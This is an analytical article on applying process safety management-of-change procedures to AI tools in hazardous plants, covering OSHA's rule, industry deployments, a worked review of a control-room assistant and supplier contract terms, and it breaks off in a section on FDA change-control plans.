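# Management of change for AI tools in hazardous operations

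## How plants review changes, and the AI tools now arriving

Management of change, or change review for short, is the written procedure a hazardous site such as a refinery or chemical plant uses to review and authorise a change before making it. It is part of process safety management, the wider system of rules and practices for preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases. Engineers developed change review for changes to pipes, chemicals and control equipment. Plants are now adding AI tools that search maintenance records, predict failures, advise control room operators and, in a few places, move valves.

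It is unclear whether change review catches the hazards that AI tools bring. Some arise after installation, when the supplier changes the software without telling the plant, or when managers cut staff the tool seems to make unnecessary. Hardly anyone has studied AI tools under change review, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from rule texts, accident investigations, labour disputes and experiments on AI models.

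### Why unreviewed changes are dangerous

Designers choose a plant's relief valves, pipe supports, alarms and operating limits for one arrangement of equipment and one range of conditions. Changing the equipment arrangement can defeat one of these protections without anyone touching it. The plant may then run normally for weeks, because the protection matters only when pressure or temperature strays. Smooth running is therefore poor evidence that a change was safe, and people with the right knowledge have to check beforehand whether the change would break any of the design's assumptions.

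The standard example is the explosion at the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, on 1 June 1974, which killed 28 workers. *Flixborough 50 Years On* (Turney, 2024) traces it to a hurried repair. The plant passed hot cyclohexane, a flammable liquid, through six reactors in a row, and in late March staff found a two-metre crack in the fifth. Managers decided to remove that reactor and join the fourth to the sixth with a temporary pipe. The site's mechanical engineer had left earlier in the year, and an electrical engineer was coordinating the work. Staff drew the dog-legged pipe in chalk on the workshop floor, propped it on scaffolding and had the plant ready to restart four days after the decision. Nobody calculated the turning force that the pressure would put on the offset pipe, or consulted the maker of the flexible bellows at each end. Later calculations showed that the bellows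 would very probably fail at a gauge pressure of 10.3 to 10.4 bar, below the 11 bar at which the relief valve would open, so the new pipe had made the valve useless as protection. The plant ran this way for two months. The British safety regulator's summary, *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974* (HSE), records no pressure test of the installed pipework, but Turney reports a nitrogen test at 9 bar, which was too low to expose the weakness. The British Standard called for a hydraulic test at 14.3 bar. The official inquiry blamed "a modification which destroyed its integrity", and the industry concluded that plants need management of change procedures, which Nypro did not have.

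### The US rule, step by step

In the United States, the duty to review changes comes from 29 CFR 1910.119, a regulation that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) issued in 1992. The government's online edition, eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, gives the current text. The regulation applies to processes that hold a listed chemical at or above its threshold quantity, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid. It exempts some workplaces, including oil and gas drilling operations and remote sites with no permanent staff.

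Paragraph (l) of the regulation deals with management of change, and it is short. An employer must write and follow procedures for managing changes of five kinds:

- process chemicals, such as a new raw material;
- technology, which includes production rates, catalysts and operating conditions;
- equipment, from the metal of a pipe to alarms and interlocks (automatic trips) and, in OSHA's guidance, "computer program revisions";
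- procedures, meaning the written instructions for running the process;
- facilities, where the change affects a process that the regulation covers.

Staffing is not on the list, but Fairfax (2009), in *Management of Organizational Change*, told OSHA's regional offices that a staffing cut calls for review when it changes one of the five listed items.

The regulation exempts only replacements in kind, defining one as "a replacement which satisfies the design specification". If a pump fails and the fitters install another that meets the original specification, nobody has to review the swap. The swap counts as a change if the specification names the seal material and the new pump's seal is made of something else. A vague specification therefore exempts parts that behave differently from the originals. Likewise, if a plant has specified an AI tool only as something that answers operators' questions,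 every later version will satisfy the specification, however differently it answers.

What the employer has to do before a change is easiest to follow with an example. Suppose a plant wants to run a distillation column hotter than the limit in its operating procedures, to raise output. Operators may move freely inside the established limits, but Appendix C, the non-binding guidance that OSHA attached to the regulation, puts any operation outside them under change review. Paragraph (l) then lists five considerations for the plant to address first:

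1. The technical basis for the change. Engineers show why the column, and the equipment downstream of it, can take the higher temperature.
2. The impact on safety and health. Reviewers ask, for instance, whether the relief valve is still large enough and whether the hotter liquid will corrode the metal faster.
3. Modifications to operating procedures. Somebody writes the new limit, and the steps for an operator who finds the column above it.
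4. The time period. The plant decides whether this is a month's trial or a permanent change.
5. Authorisation. The procedure settles who has to approve the change before anyone makes it.

The time period matters because temporary changes have caused a number of catastrophes, according to Appendix C. They tend to become permanent without a time limit that somebody monitors. When a temporary change ends, the employer uses the same procedure to make sure that equipment and instructions return to their original condition.

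Paragraph (l) does not specify how detailed the review must be. Appendix C suggests a checklist and one authorised reviewer where the impact is "minor and well understood". For complex or significant changes, it suggests a formal hazard evaluation, with approval from the operations, maintenance and safety departments. The employer decides which review a change needs, and has to make this important judgement before the studies that would show whether it was right.

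Before the affected part of the process starts up, the employer must inform and train the people who operate it, along with any maintenance and contract workers whose tasks the change will affect. The employer must also update its records, including the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is a written file on the chemicals, technology and equipment of the process. The file includes safe upper and lower limits, piping diagrams, relief system design and interlocks. In the example, the column's new temperature limit goes into both the operating procedures and this file.

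All of this begins only when somebody recognises that a change is under way, so under Appendix C employers should establish ways to detect changes, including temporary ones. Staff can spot a length of pipe on scaffolding by walking past it, but they can see much less of software that a supplier runs on its own computers.

### Process hazard analysis and pre-startup review

Process hazard analysis, another part of the regulation connected to change review, is a structured team study of what can go wrong in a process and what guards against it. The employer may choose among several methods, from what-if questions to the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), in which the team goes through the plant section by section and asks what would happen if flow, pressure or temperature departed from the design. The team needs expertise in engineering and operations. At least one member must be an employee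 with experience of that process, and one must know the method. The study must cover human factors and the consequences of engineering or administrative controls failing.

The analysis records hazards and safeguards, which reviewers can use as a baseline for assessing a proposed change. Under Appendix C, employers should also keep copies of process changes where the next analysis team can find them. A team must update and revalidate the analysis at least every five years, but paragraph (l) does not require the employer to redo it for each change in between. If someone wrongly passes a change as minor, it could therefore be up to five years before a full team examines it, or longer if nobody recorded the change.

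The pre-startup safety review is the last check before a new or modified process runs. Before hazardous chemicals enter the process, the employer confirms that the construction matches the design, that adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place, and that operators have completed their training. For a modified facility, the employer also confirms that the change has met the requirements of paragraph (l). A modified facility needs this review only when the change is big enough to require revising the process safety information. For example, a plant that rewrites an operating procedure without changing its limits, drawings or interlocks has to review the change but does not need a pre-startup review.

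Other jurisdictions impose similar duties, worded differently. In the European Union, the Seveso III Directive of 2012 requires a major-hazard site's safety management system to address management of change. Britain's equivalent is the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015, known as COMAH. Norway applies the Seveso rules on land through its own major-accident regulations, while the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority (Havtil) regulates its petroleum companies, chiefly under the Management Regulations.

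### Where AI tools sit in a plant

Engineers commonly describe a plant's computers and networks with the Purdue model, a stack of levels that runs from the instruments on the process up to the office. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, use it in joint guidance with agencies from five other countries on AI in operational technology, meaning the computers, controllers and networks that monitor or run physical equipment. Their examples, in shortened form, are these:

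| Purdue level | What sits there | Examples of AI use |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors, valves and other field devices | Source of data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies or help to hold a safe state |
| 2 | Control systems and operators' screens for one process or line | Models that look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
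| 3 | Site-wide systems, including the historian (the database of past readings) | Maintenance prediction; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes; analysis of plant data |

The agencies distinguish two kinds of software. Predictive models learn from past data to forecast or classify something, such as whether a bearing is about to fail, and typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models generate replies to questions or instructions in ordinary language. Their developers usually build in some randomness, so the same question may get different answers. Language models typically work at levels 4 and 5, perhaps on data that the plant has exported from the levels below. From here on, "AI assistant" means a tool that uses a language model to answer questions or recommend actions to plant staff.

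A tool's Purdue level roughly indicates how an error could reach the process. A wrong answer from a tool on the business network does harm only if a person acts on it, while software at levels 1 and 2 may be able to move a valve directly. Suppliers tend to describe what their products do without giving the Purdue level, so the level has to be inferred from the product's function.

### What the tools do

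The AI tools furthest from the process are those that search documents. Fanichet's *Refining Intelligence* describes two that TotalEnergies has used at its Antwerp refinery since February 2024. MILAa searches more than 1,000 reports on the root causes of past failures. JAFAR, a generative assistant, summarises those reports and translates them into four languages, using a company dictionary of technical terms. Fanichet, who works for the supplier, Sinequa, writes that the tools informed decisions that helped to prevent three major equipment failures in the first six months. Such tools fit levels 4 and 5. They can still affect safety, because an engineer who reads a summary that gives the wrong cause of a pump failure may order the wrong repair.

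Tools that predict failures sit lower, at levels 2 and 3, because they need live readings. TotalEnergies has tried several at its refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on the coker, a unit that heats heavy residual oil until it cracks into lighter products. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) relays the results that Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented at a meeting of Honeywell's users. One model warned of dips in steam pressure 10 to 18 minutes earlier than staff had known of them before. That is useful time, because such a dip can trip a compressor and shut the unit down. Operators had acted on at least two of the warnings. Another model predicted the levels in the coke drums with 75% accuracy, and the refinery did not keep it, because the decision to switch drums also depends on conditions outside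 the model. (The heater model, which predicts when to clean coke out of the tubes, scored about the same, and Klein thought it promising. Evidently the accuracy figure alone did not decide the matter.)

The Port Arthur project also includes an advisory tool, which the refinery has been trying out since January 2026. It gives alarm guidance to board operators, who run process units from the control room. The tool uses past events, earlier alarms and piping diagrams to suggest a response, and covers more than 300 of the coker's tags, or named measurement and control points. Its AI models work offline, and the refinery's own experts checked and approved the guidance. This suits change review fairly well because the reviewers have a finite body of advice to read. Klein also said that working with large language models was new to him, which suggests that at least part of the system uses one. If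 so, it supports the control room, which is some way below the business networks in the plant's network hierarchy, where the agencies expect to find language models.

Evonik Oxeno, a German chemical producer, uses a different kind of advisory tool, COMPAS, at its sites in Marl and Antwerp. Evonik described it in November 2026. Engineers first simulated more than a million operating scenarios with physical models that they had checked against real plant data. They then trained AI models to reproduce the results in a fraction of a second. COMPAS reads current process data and uses a dashboard to recommend an efficient way to run the plant, and the operator decides whether to follow the recommendation. Evonik reports that in the first applications, steam consumption per unit of product fell by about 6% and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 8.8%. COMPAS does not appear to use a language model,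 so it is not an AI assistant in the strict sense, but it raises some of the same questions. Plants of this type often run with a margin to protect product quality, and COMPAS saves energy by finding operating points that need less margin. As long as those points stay inside the limits in the operating procedures, no single recommendation needs a change review, but whether the plant should review the adoption of the tool is a separate question.

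A few tools adjust the process without waiting for an operator, usually by changing valve positions or setpoints (the target values that controllers hold), which puts them at levels 1 and 2. The longest-running example controls a distillation column at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), sponsored by the supplier Yokogawa, describes its history. Operators had been adjusting two valves about every 15 minutes, a job that conventional control software had not managed well. Engineers trained a model on a simulator using reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. For six months the model only made recommendations, and operators entered the ones they accepted by hand. It then ran the column for 35 days in early 2022 without a manual takeover, and it has now been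 in service for more than four years. ENEOS reports about 40% less steam use than under manual control.

At ENEOS, fixed rules limit what the model can do, operators can switch it off, and the plant's existing alarms and interlocks still work. The ENEOS manager who presented the project said that the model "was never the only safety barrier". Many plants also have a safety instrumented system, a separate system that automatically brings the process to a safe state when a measurement passes a set limit. A tool that adjusts valves can work alongside such a system without any control over it.

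Agents go further, in that they take in data, make decisions and start actions with some independence, often over a range of tasks that nobody has fully listed. The best-known case of 2026 is at Ruwais in Abu Dhabi, where the petrochemical company Borouge has worked with the control-system supplier Honeywell. In January Borouge announced that it had completed a proof of concept for "AI-powered autonomous operations" in live production. It said the results indicated the potential to raise efficiency by up to 20%, reduce downtime by 20% and lower operating costs by up to 15%. In June Honeywell (2026) introduced the product, Experion Cognition, with sales due to start in the third quarter. Its agents make recommendations and "automated decisions" to resolve abnormal situations on the operator's behalf. According to Honeywell, the platform predicted trouble an average of 5 to 10 minutes before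 alarms in several pilots. The product is part of Honeywell's distributed control system, the network of controllers and screens from which operators run a plant, so it sits at about level 2.

These are the companies' own claims, and the two announcements differ somewhat in tone. Honeywell's head of process automation spoke of bringing autonomous control rooms "into production", while Borouge was still planning further demonstrations and assessing whether to extend the technology. Neither company reported how often the agents acted or were wrong. Neither mentioned a change review, but one would not expect a press release to, so Borouge may or may not have carried one out. Honeywell did say that the product could widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced operators run plants with knowledge comparable to a veteran's, so a plant that bought it for those reasons would be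 changing its staffing as well as its software.

Other agents rely on people to act. In September 2026 the American firm ControlRooms launched four: one detects anomalies, one suggests remedies, one records operators' spoken or typed observations, and one drafts the summary that an outgoing shift leaves for the next. The firm says it is live at more than 30 plants. Its chief executive said that every alert, operator interaction and resolution "makes the agents smarter". A tool that changes with use is awkward for reviewers because there may never be a distinct change to review.

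It is hard to say how far any of this has spread. *How Close Is the Chemical Industry to True Autonomy?*, a trade overview published by Chemical Processing in May 2026, cites a survey of 400 executives by the equipment maker Schneider Electric. Energy and chemical companies averaged 3.52 out of 5 on its scale of autonomy. At level 3, automation corrects defined abnormal conditions within programmed limits, and at level 4, systems make some operational decisions independently. The article also quotes Sundeep Ravande, whose company sells software to such plants, describing customers who still rely on paper, walkie-talkies and binders. Both accounts may be right, since a plant can have sophisticated process control and a paper logbook. The article concludes that most chemical plants are highly automated but still depend on people to oversee them.

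## First view: existing change review is enough if it is applied

People who hold this view think a plant should put an AI tool through the same change review as a new control system, and do the review properly. The rule sets out what an employer has to settle before a change and leaves the method to the employer. It names no particular technology, so a new one does not make it out of date. If AI tools are getting into plants without scrutiny, the plants are failing to apply the procedure they have, and they would probably neglect a second one.

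Shah (2026) states this view most directly in *5 AI Trends Defining the Future of Process Safety*, which tells readers of the trade magazine EHS Today to "treat AI deployment as a change". That means assessing the hazards and consulting the affected workers before and after launch. Shah also wants a clearly defined task, an accountable owner and a limited pilot, which the plant expands only after the team has evaluated the tool's performance. The article is mainly about agents that do safety-department work, linking incident reports, inspections and change requests, but the advice would apply equally to a control room.

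Government agencies have given similar advice. In December 2025, CISA and ASD's ACSC issued guidance on AI in operational technology (OT), together with the US National Security Agency's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cybersecurity agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. It has no legal force of its own. The agencies tell operators to integrate AI "the same as any new OT systems", by testing it for effects on safety and checking that any new network connections fit the site's existing policy. They also want plants to assess AI within their existing risk processes and add its failures to their existing safety and emergency procedures. They only partly share this view, because they also ask for special terms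 from suppliers and warn against using language models for safety decisions.

PERA, the enterprise architecture behind the Purdue model, includes a similar principle. Once a plant has started up, any change to the "line of automation", the boundary between what people do and what machines do, has to go through the site's change review.

In Britain the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) enforces laws that mostly set objectives without prescribing how to meet them, and it concludes that these laws apply "regardless of the technology being used". An employer whose use of AI affects health and safety must assess the risk and reduce it so far as is reasonably practicable. HSE Network's *A look at the HSE's regulatory approach to Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) dates the statement to January 2026 and reads it as a refusal to treat AI as an exceptional category of risk. That seems right, though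 HSE says it wants to "reach a point where AI risk is no longer novel", which implies it is novel now. HSE plans to publish new guidance in 2026/27 on how the existing law applies to AI.

The position of the professional bodies is less clear. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, brings companies together to write guidelines for the industry (CCPS, 2026). OSHA's Appendix C already refers employers to it for methods of hazard analysis, so a CCPS guideline on AI could influence plants without any change to the rule. Some speakers at the profession's conferences, giving their own opinions, are uneasy. Wheatley (2025), an engineer who specialises in safety-related control systems, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Abnormal Situation Management*, an abstract for the Hazards Australasia conference, that AI has guidelines but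 not the strict regulations customary for safety-critical equipment. Wheatley wants the industry to agree on a basis for using AI before AI plays a part in a major accident.

### The precedent of digital control

The historical argument for this view is that the American rule has accommodated a new technology before. In 1999 ISA, a standards body for instrumentation, asked OSHA whether a company that followed S84.01, ISA's standard for safety instrumented systems, would satisfy the rule. The standard covers programmable electronics, which the rule never mentions.

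OSHA (2000) answered that the rule already covered these systems, because they are process equipment. Employers therefore had to record which design codes they had used, document that the system followed "recognized and generally accepted good engineering practices", write operating procedures for it, and inspect and test it. OSHA accepted S84.01 as one statement of good practice, though not the only one. It called the rule "performance-oriented", meaning that employers can choose how to comply where the rule does not specify a method. *OSHA Endorses ISA-84 Standards for Use in Process Safety Management* reports that the agency later accepted the 2004 version of the standard in the same way.

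OSHA also applied the rule to digital equipment. Control Global's *ANSI/ISA standard affects existing SISs* describes a citation issued to Formosa Plastics in October 2004, six months after an explosion at its plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, killed five workers. One item alleged that the company had no documentation showing that its programmable controllers and distributed control systems, installed before 1997, complied with good practice such as S84.01.

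The precedent is real, but it depended on a written engineering standard that defined "good practice". AI in plants does not have much of one yet. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that current international AI standards are broadly designed for office-type information technology, so an inspector today would have little to compare a plant's control-room assistant with. A defender could fairly reply that digital safety systems began the same way, since the rule dates from 1992 and S84.01 from 1996. The gap may therefore close eventually, but plants are installing the tools now, and in the Formosa case OSHA issued its citation only after people had died.

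The two technologies also differ in how fully people can describe their logic. A programmable controller runs the logic that engineers loaded until somebody loads something else, and anyone can write that logic down as rules, such as closing a valve when the level passes a set mark. OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management (Nonmandatory)* (Appendix C) advises that operating instructions for computerised control should "describe the logic of the software", because otherwise operators may not be able to see it. Nobody can write down a language model's logic in the same sense. Some tools try to explain a model's reasoning, but CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether they would be adequate for operational technology.

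### Reviewing a control-room assistant

A fairer test of this view is to work through a review. In an invented example, three board operators in a control room run a refinery unit with a furnace and a distillation column. The refinery wants to subscribe to an AI assistant that runs on the supplier's computers. The assistant would read live measurements and a copy of the operating procedures, and recommend steps on a screen when something went wrong. It could not move a valve. The refinery treats this as a change and assembles a process engineer, a control-systems engineer, a safety specialist and one of the board operators. They work through the five considerations in the eCFR text of paragraph (l).

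The technical basis comes first. A competent team would ask:

- What is the tool for, and which upsets should it stay out of?
- Has anyone replayed this unit's past upsets through it, and how often was the advice wrong, late or missing?
- Which instruments does it read, and what does it do when one of them is faulty?
- How many of its warnings will be real?

The reason for buying the tool can point to a hazard. In the 2024 conference paper *AI and Process Safety*, Frank hoped that AI could help fill the gaps left as senior staff retire and younger staff change jobs more often. If this refinery wants an assistant for that reason, it is losing the people best able to recognise bad advice.

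CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to compare a tool's false positives with how often true ones occur. Suppose the assistant checks the unit every five minutes, and a real problem is developing in one check out of 1,000. Suppose also that it catches 95% of real problems and gives a false warning in 1% of the other checks. Over 1,000 checks, or about three and a half days, it will give about ten false warnings and one real one. Operators may well stop reading the warnings if ten in eleven are false.

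The second consideration is the impact on safety and health. The team could run a small hazard and operability study, which uses standard guide words such as "more" or "less". Chambers (2025), in *A Risk Assessment Approach for Artificial Intelligence (AI) based Systems*, proposes additional guide words for AI, including "misinterpretation", "overconfidence" and "drift". Chambers works in HSE's Science Division but was not stating HSE policy. In the talk's worked example of "misinterpretation", a driverless vehicle in a factory mistakes a reflective floor for open space. Using the same guide word for the refinery's assistant, the team might consider whether it could mistake the reading from a stuck level transmitter for a steady level. Under "overconfidence", they might consider whether the assistant could word a guess as firmly as a step copied from the procedures.

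The team would probably end up with at least these four hazards:

| Hazard | How it could arise on this unit | What the team might require |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice in an upset | A level transmitter sticks, and the assistant recommends more feed to a column that is already overfilling | Operators check the advice against a second instrument before acting |
| Loss of the tool | The supplier's service or the network link fails halfway through an upset | A clear sign on the screen that the tool is down, and regular drills without it |
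| Stale procedures | Engineers lower the furnace's temperature limit, but the assistant still has the old document | One person updates both copies, and the assistant displays the revision it is using |
| Extra alarms | The assistant's warnings arrive on top of the control system's own alarms | A limit on warnings per shift, and a log of which ones were real |

None of these is unusual. *Understanding How Industry Uses AI in HSE-Regulated Sectors* (Chambers, Anderson and colleagues, 2025) covers 247 uses of AI across 14 sectors, collected from HSE staff and an anonymous survey. Reported risks included over-reliance on AI safety systems, loss of skills and errors that AI introduced into safety assessments. Language models were already widely used to help write risk assessments, so one may well help to draft the review of the refinery's assistant, and the team should at least know if it does.

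Wrong advice can weaken a safeguard that appears unchanged on paper. Engineers often estimate risk by layer of protection analysis, in which they multiply the yearly frequency of an initial fault by each safeguard's probability of failure. The multiplication is valid only if the safeguards fail independently. Suppose the column's level control fails once in ten years, an operator mishandles one high-level alarm in ten, and the safety instrumented system fails one time in a hundred. The column then overfills 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

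Suppose the control failed because its transmitter stuck. The high-level alarm comes from a separate switch and sounds correctly, but the assistant reads the stuck transmitter and tells the operator that the alarm is false. The operator is then no longer an independent safeguard. If operators always believed the assistant, the figure would rise tenfold to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years. The automatic trip would still work, but the plant would rely on it far more than its hazard analysis assumed.

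Chambers found a similar weakness in the factory vehicle. With four safeguards, the estimated frequency of a collision caused by drift was one in a million per year, against a target of one in 100,000. But one of the four was the vehicle's own anomaly detection, which might fail together with the main AI if engineers had trained both on similar data. Without that safeguard, the estimate rises to exactly the target.

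Modifications to operating procedures are the third consideration. The team would ask:

- When should an operator consult the assistant, and when is there no time?
- Which takes priority if the assistant and the written procedure disagree?
- Do the other two operators see what the assistant has recommended to their colleague?
- Who updates the assistant's copy of the procedures, and how soon after a change?

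The rule already requires written steps for correcting a departure from the operating limits, and the employer must certify every year that the procedures are current and accurate. An assistant that suggests different steps is in effect a second, unwritten procedure that nobody has certified. The simplest remedy is to restrict it to recommending steps from the approved procedures, with page references. This makes the tool less useful, since operators may want help most when the procedures do not fit the situation, but it lets reviewers check the recommendations against the approved text.

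CISA and ASD's ACSC also suggest putting recommendations from tools that only advise through the existing change management process. This works well for a recommendation to replace a bearing next month, but not when an operator has two minutes to decide whether to cut the feed. For urgent advice, reviewers have to decide in advance what kinds of recommendation an operator may accept.

The fourth item is the time period. The team would probably start with a trial, as Shah advises, and would ask when it ends, what results would justify keeping the tool, and who will judge them. The team may not learn much about upsets from a short trial. If the unit averages four serious upsets a year, at random times, a three-month trial has about a 37% chance of including none. The team would therefore also need to test the assistant on recorded or simulated upsets. It should also ask how the plant would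 return to working without the assistant at the end of the trial, since operators who have relied on it for months may need some retraining.

A successful trial can also make people too confident that the tool will work with existing systems. In Chemical Processing's *Process Safety* (2025), a podcast episode on AI for compliance work, the reliability engineer Dheerajkumar Narang described companies that approve a digital system after a successful pilot and overlook how it will fit with the systems they already have. For the assistant, those systems would include the document system that holds the current procedures and the alarm system whose load the assistant adds to.

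The last of the five considerations is authorisation. An assistant that operates no equipment could easily pass as a minor change, needing only a checklist and one reviewer. Given what it found about the alarm response, a competent team would instead seek the wider approval meant for significant changes, and would add cybersecurity staff because of the new connection to an outside company. It would also ask who owns the tool from day to day and who may switch it off at night without asking permission.

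Before the assistant goes live, the refinery has to inform and train everyone whose job it affects. OSHA recommends simulators for practising upsets, and the most useful exercise would probably have the assistant give plausible but wrong advice. Operators should have had a say well before this point, since the rule requires employers to consult employees on process hazard analyses and on developing the other parts of the safety programme. A careful refinery would also do a pre-startup safety review, though the rule might not require one, because a tool that reads data and gives advice may not change anything in the process safety information.

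### What the form does not prompt anyone to ask

The team found all four hazards with ordinary questions and familiar methods, which supports this view. But the team was assumed to be competent, and it asked much more than the paperwork would have prompted. OSHA lists what a typical change form may include: the purpose and technical basis of the change, safety and health considerations, changes to procedures, inspection and testing, piping diagrams, electrical classification, training, a pre-startup inspection, the duration of a temporary change, and approvals. A hurried engineer could truthfully fill in every field for the assistant, writing "none" or "not applicable" in several, and get the change approved.

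The form has no field for who can alter the item after approval. A pump is altered by the plant's own fitters or contractors, who work under its procedures, but the supplier can alter the assistant from another country. The form also has no place to record which version of the model the team tested or whether the supplier has promised to announce a new one. Other parts of the rule do not fill these gaps. The paragraph on contractors covers firms that do maintenance, renovation or specialty work "on or adjacent to" the process, which probably does not include a software company working remotely. Another paragraph stops an employer from withholding information from its hazard analysis team as a trade secret, but it does not require the supplier to disclose anything.

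Staffing is missing from the form as well. The review assumed three board operators, one of whom could check the assistant's advice while the other two ran the unit. If managers cut the number to two a year later because the assistant was working well, nothing on the form would lead anyone to reopen the review. The form also has no question about how operators will behave once they are used to the tool. On the day of approval they are trained and probably suspicious of it, but after a year of mostly good advice they may have stopped checking. The regulator, HSE, evidently does not consider the matter settled, since its programme for 2026/27 includes research on this kind of "cognitive offloading" in major-hazard industries.

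Defenders have a good answer to much of this criticism, which is that the list comes from a non-binding appendix, so a plant can add fields for model version, staffing and follow-up checks without waiting for a regulator. But the plant has to know that it needs them, and the plants most likely to know are those that would have reviewed the change carefully anyway.

Reviewers also cannot establish what will happen later by asking better questions on the first day. Chambers thinks that traditional methods can be adapted to AI but warns that reassessment at fixed intervals, or after a trigger, can miss some risks that vary over time. The rule's intervals are long, at three years for a compliance audit and five for revalidating the hazard analysis. The typical form has a field for the date a temporary change must end, but none for a date to check that a permanent change still works as it did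 when the plant approved it.

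## Second view: change review needs new triggers and new supplier terms

People who hold the second view accept that a competent team could find the main hazards of a control-room assistant when approving it. They worry about later changes that start at the supplier and have no owner at the plant. An engineer who wants to run a column hotter has to fill in a form and then owns the change. When a supplier updates the assistant, the person who decides works for another company, may never have heard of the refinery, and has no duties under its procedures.

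Supporters of this view would keep the five considerations in paragraph (l) and add to the procedure around them. The plant would keep a register of its AI components and list the events that reopen a review. Its contracts would require suppliers to report events the plant cannot see, and it would test each update before operators used it. Support for this comes mostly from cybersecurity guidance, medical device regulation and European product law. None of these was written for a refinery's change review, so how well they apply is debatable.

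### A register and a list of triggers

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators of critical infrastructure to take an inventory of their AI components and of other components that rely on them. For the refinery's assistant, a useful entry would list the supplier, the developer of the underlying model, the exact version and the date of the last test. It would also include the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before every question), the data the assistant reads, the actions it can take and the alarm responses that depend on it. The agencies say some control equipment now comes with AI built in, which will be left out of the inventory unless whoever buys the equipment asks about it.

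The triggers need to be specific, because "any significant change to the AI" leaves a busy engineer to decide what is significant. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a think-tank paper that had support or input from Apple and Microsoft among others, groups the changes that can alter an AI system's risks. They may affect the model, the software around it, its safeguards, or the people and organisations responsible for it. The paper is about European law, but the grouping works for a plant too:

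| Trigger | Example for the refinery's assistant | Who usually knows first |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The supplier moves to a newer model | Supplier |
| System prompt | The supplier tells the model to keep answers short, and it starts to leave out warnings | Supplier |
| Safeguards | The supplier loosens a filter that blocked advice on bypassing interlocks | Supplier |
| Connected data | Engineers link the assistant to the maintenance database | Plant |
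| Permissions | The assistant may now change setpoints as well as recommend them | Plant |
| Supplier | The purchasing department finds a cheaper service | Plant |
| Staffing | Managers cut the control room from three board operators to two | Plant |

Plant staff initiate the last four changes, so an ordinary change procedure could catch them if its form listed them, as California's refinery rule already lists staffing changes. The plant will probably learn of the first three only if a contract requires the supplier to report them.

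Settings belong in the register as well. CERRE gives the example of an employer that uses the vendor's controls to lower the shortlist cut-off in a high-risk recruiting tool. This may change the tool's risks even though nobody has changed the code or the training data. A control engineer who raises the assistant's warning threshold would be doing much the same thing.

### What the contract needs to cover

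The December 2025 guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC contains a list of things to demand from suppliers of operational technology:

- explicit details of the product's AI features;
- a software bill of materials, which is a list of the product's components, and information on the supply chain of its AI models, such as where they run;
- a warning if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
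- a policy on how the supplier may use the plant's data;
- an answer on whether the product can run on site, or without constant access to the supplier's cloud;
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the plant in control.

These terms would help a good deal. The plant could enter the bill of materials in its register and disable a feature if an update went badly. But the agencies ask for neither version pinning nor a notice period, so a supplier could meet every item on the list and still replace the model without warning, as long as it knew of no bad advice.

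Version pinning means fixing a tool to one named model version until the user chooses to change it. For the assistant, the contract would also have to pin the system prompt, the filters and the document search, since a change to any of them can alter the answers even if the model stays the same. Pinning keeps the old version's faults along with its tested behaviour, and CISA and ASD's ACSC want operators to update and validate their models regularly. Developers also eventually retire old versions, so unless the plant runs its own copy, pinning mostly delays a version change.

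The notice period has to be long enough for the plant to test and authorise the update. Suppose the regression test, a fixed set of cases that the plant reruns after each update, takes two weeks, and the committee that authorises changes meets once a month. If the test ends just after a meeting, the plant could need six weeks in total, so 30 days' notice would be too short and 60 would leave some room. An urgent fix for a dangerous fault cannot wait that long, so the contract could let the supplier make the fix at once if it tells the plant the same day. The plant could then switch the assistant off until it had run the test.

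Switching off the AI tool is an option only if the unit can run without it. The agencies therefore ask for failsafe mechanisms that return the process to conventional automation or manual control, and for performance thresholds below which the plant stops using the tool.

A plant may be unable to get such terms. The guidance is voluntary, and a refinery often has no contract with the model's developer because it buys from a control-system supplier, which may rent the model. A notice clause is of little use to the refinery unless the supplier has a matching clause with the developer. One refinery has little bargaining power over a large AI company, while a supplier with hundreds of industrial customers has more. This is probably the best argument for standard terms written by a regulator or an industry body, though a plant can also decline to buy a product whose supplier will not give notice.

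### Approving updates in advance: medical devices

If every notice led to a full review, engineers at a plant whose supplier updated monthly would have little time to review other changes. A predetermined change plan avoids some of this work. It is an agreement on which updates may be made, how each is tested, and what triggers a full review.

The most developed model comes from American medicine. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness, which is awkward for software that improves through retraining. In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to authorise a plan for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control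 Plan* (2024) describes what a plan should contain, and the current edition, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), asks for the same three parts:

1. A description of the modifications. The FDA wants a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on new data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use.
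2. A protocol for making and testing them. For each change, the manufacturer sets out the data, the retraining method, the tests, the pass marks and how it will inform users. It keeps the test data separate from the training data.
3. An impact assessment. The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own, the effect of one change on another, and the cumulative effect of them all.

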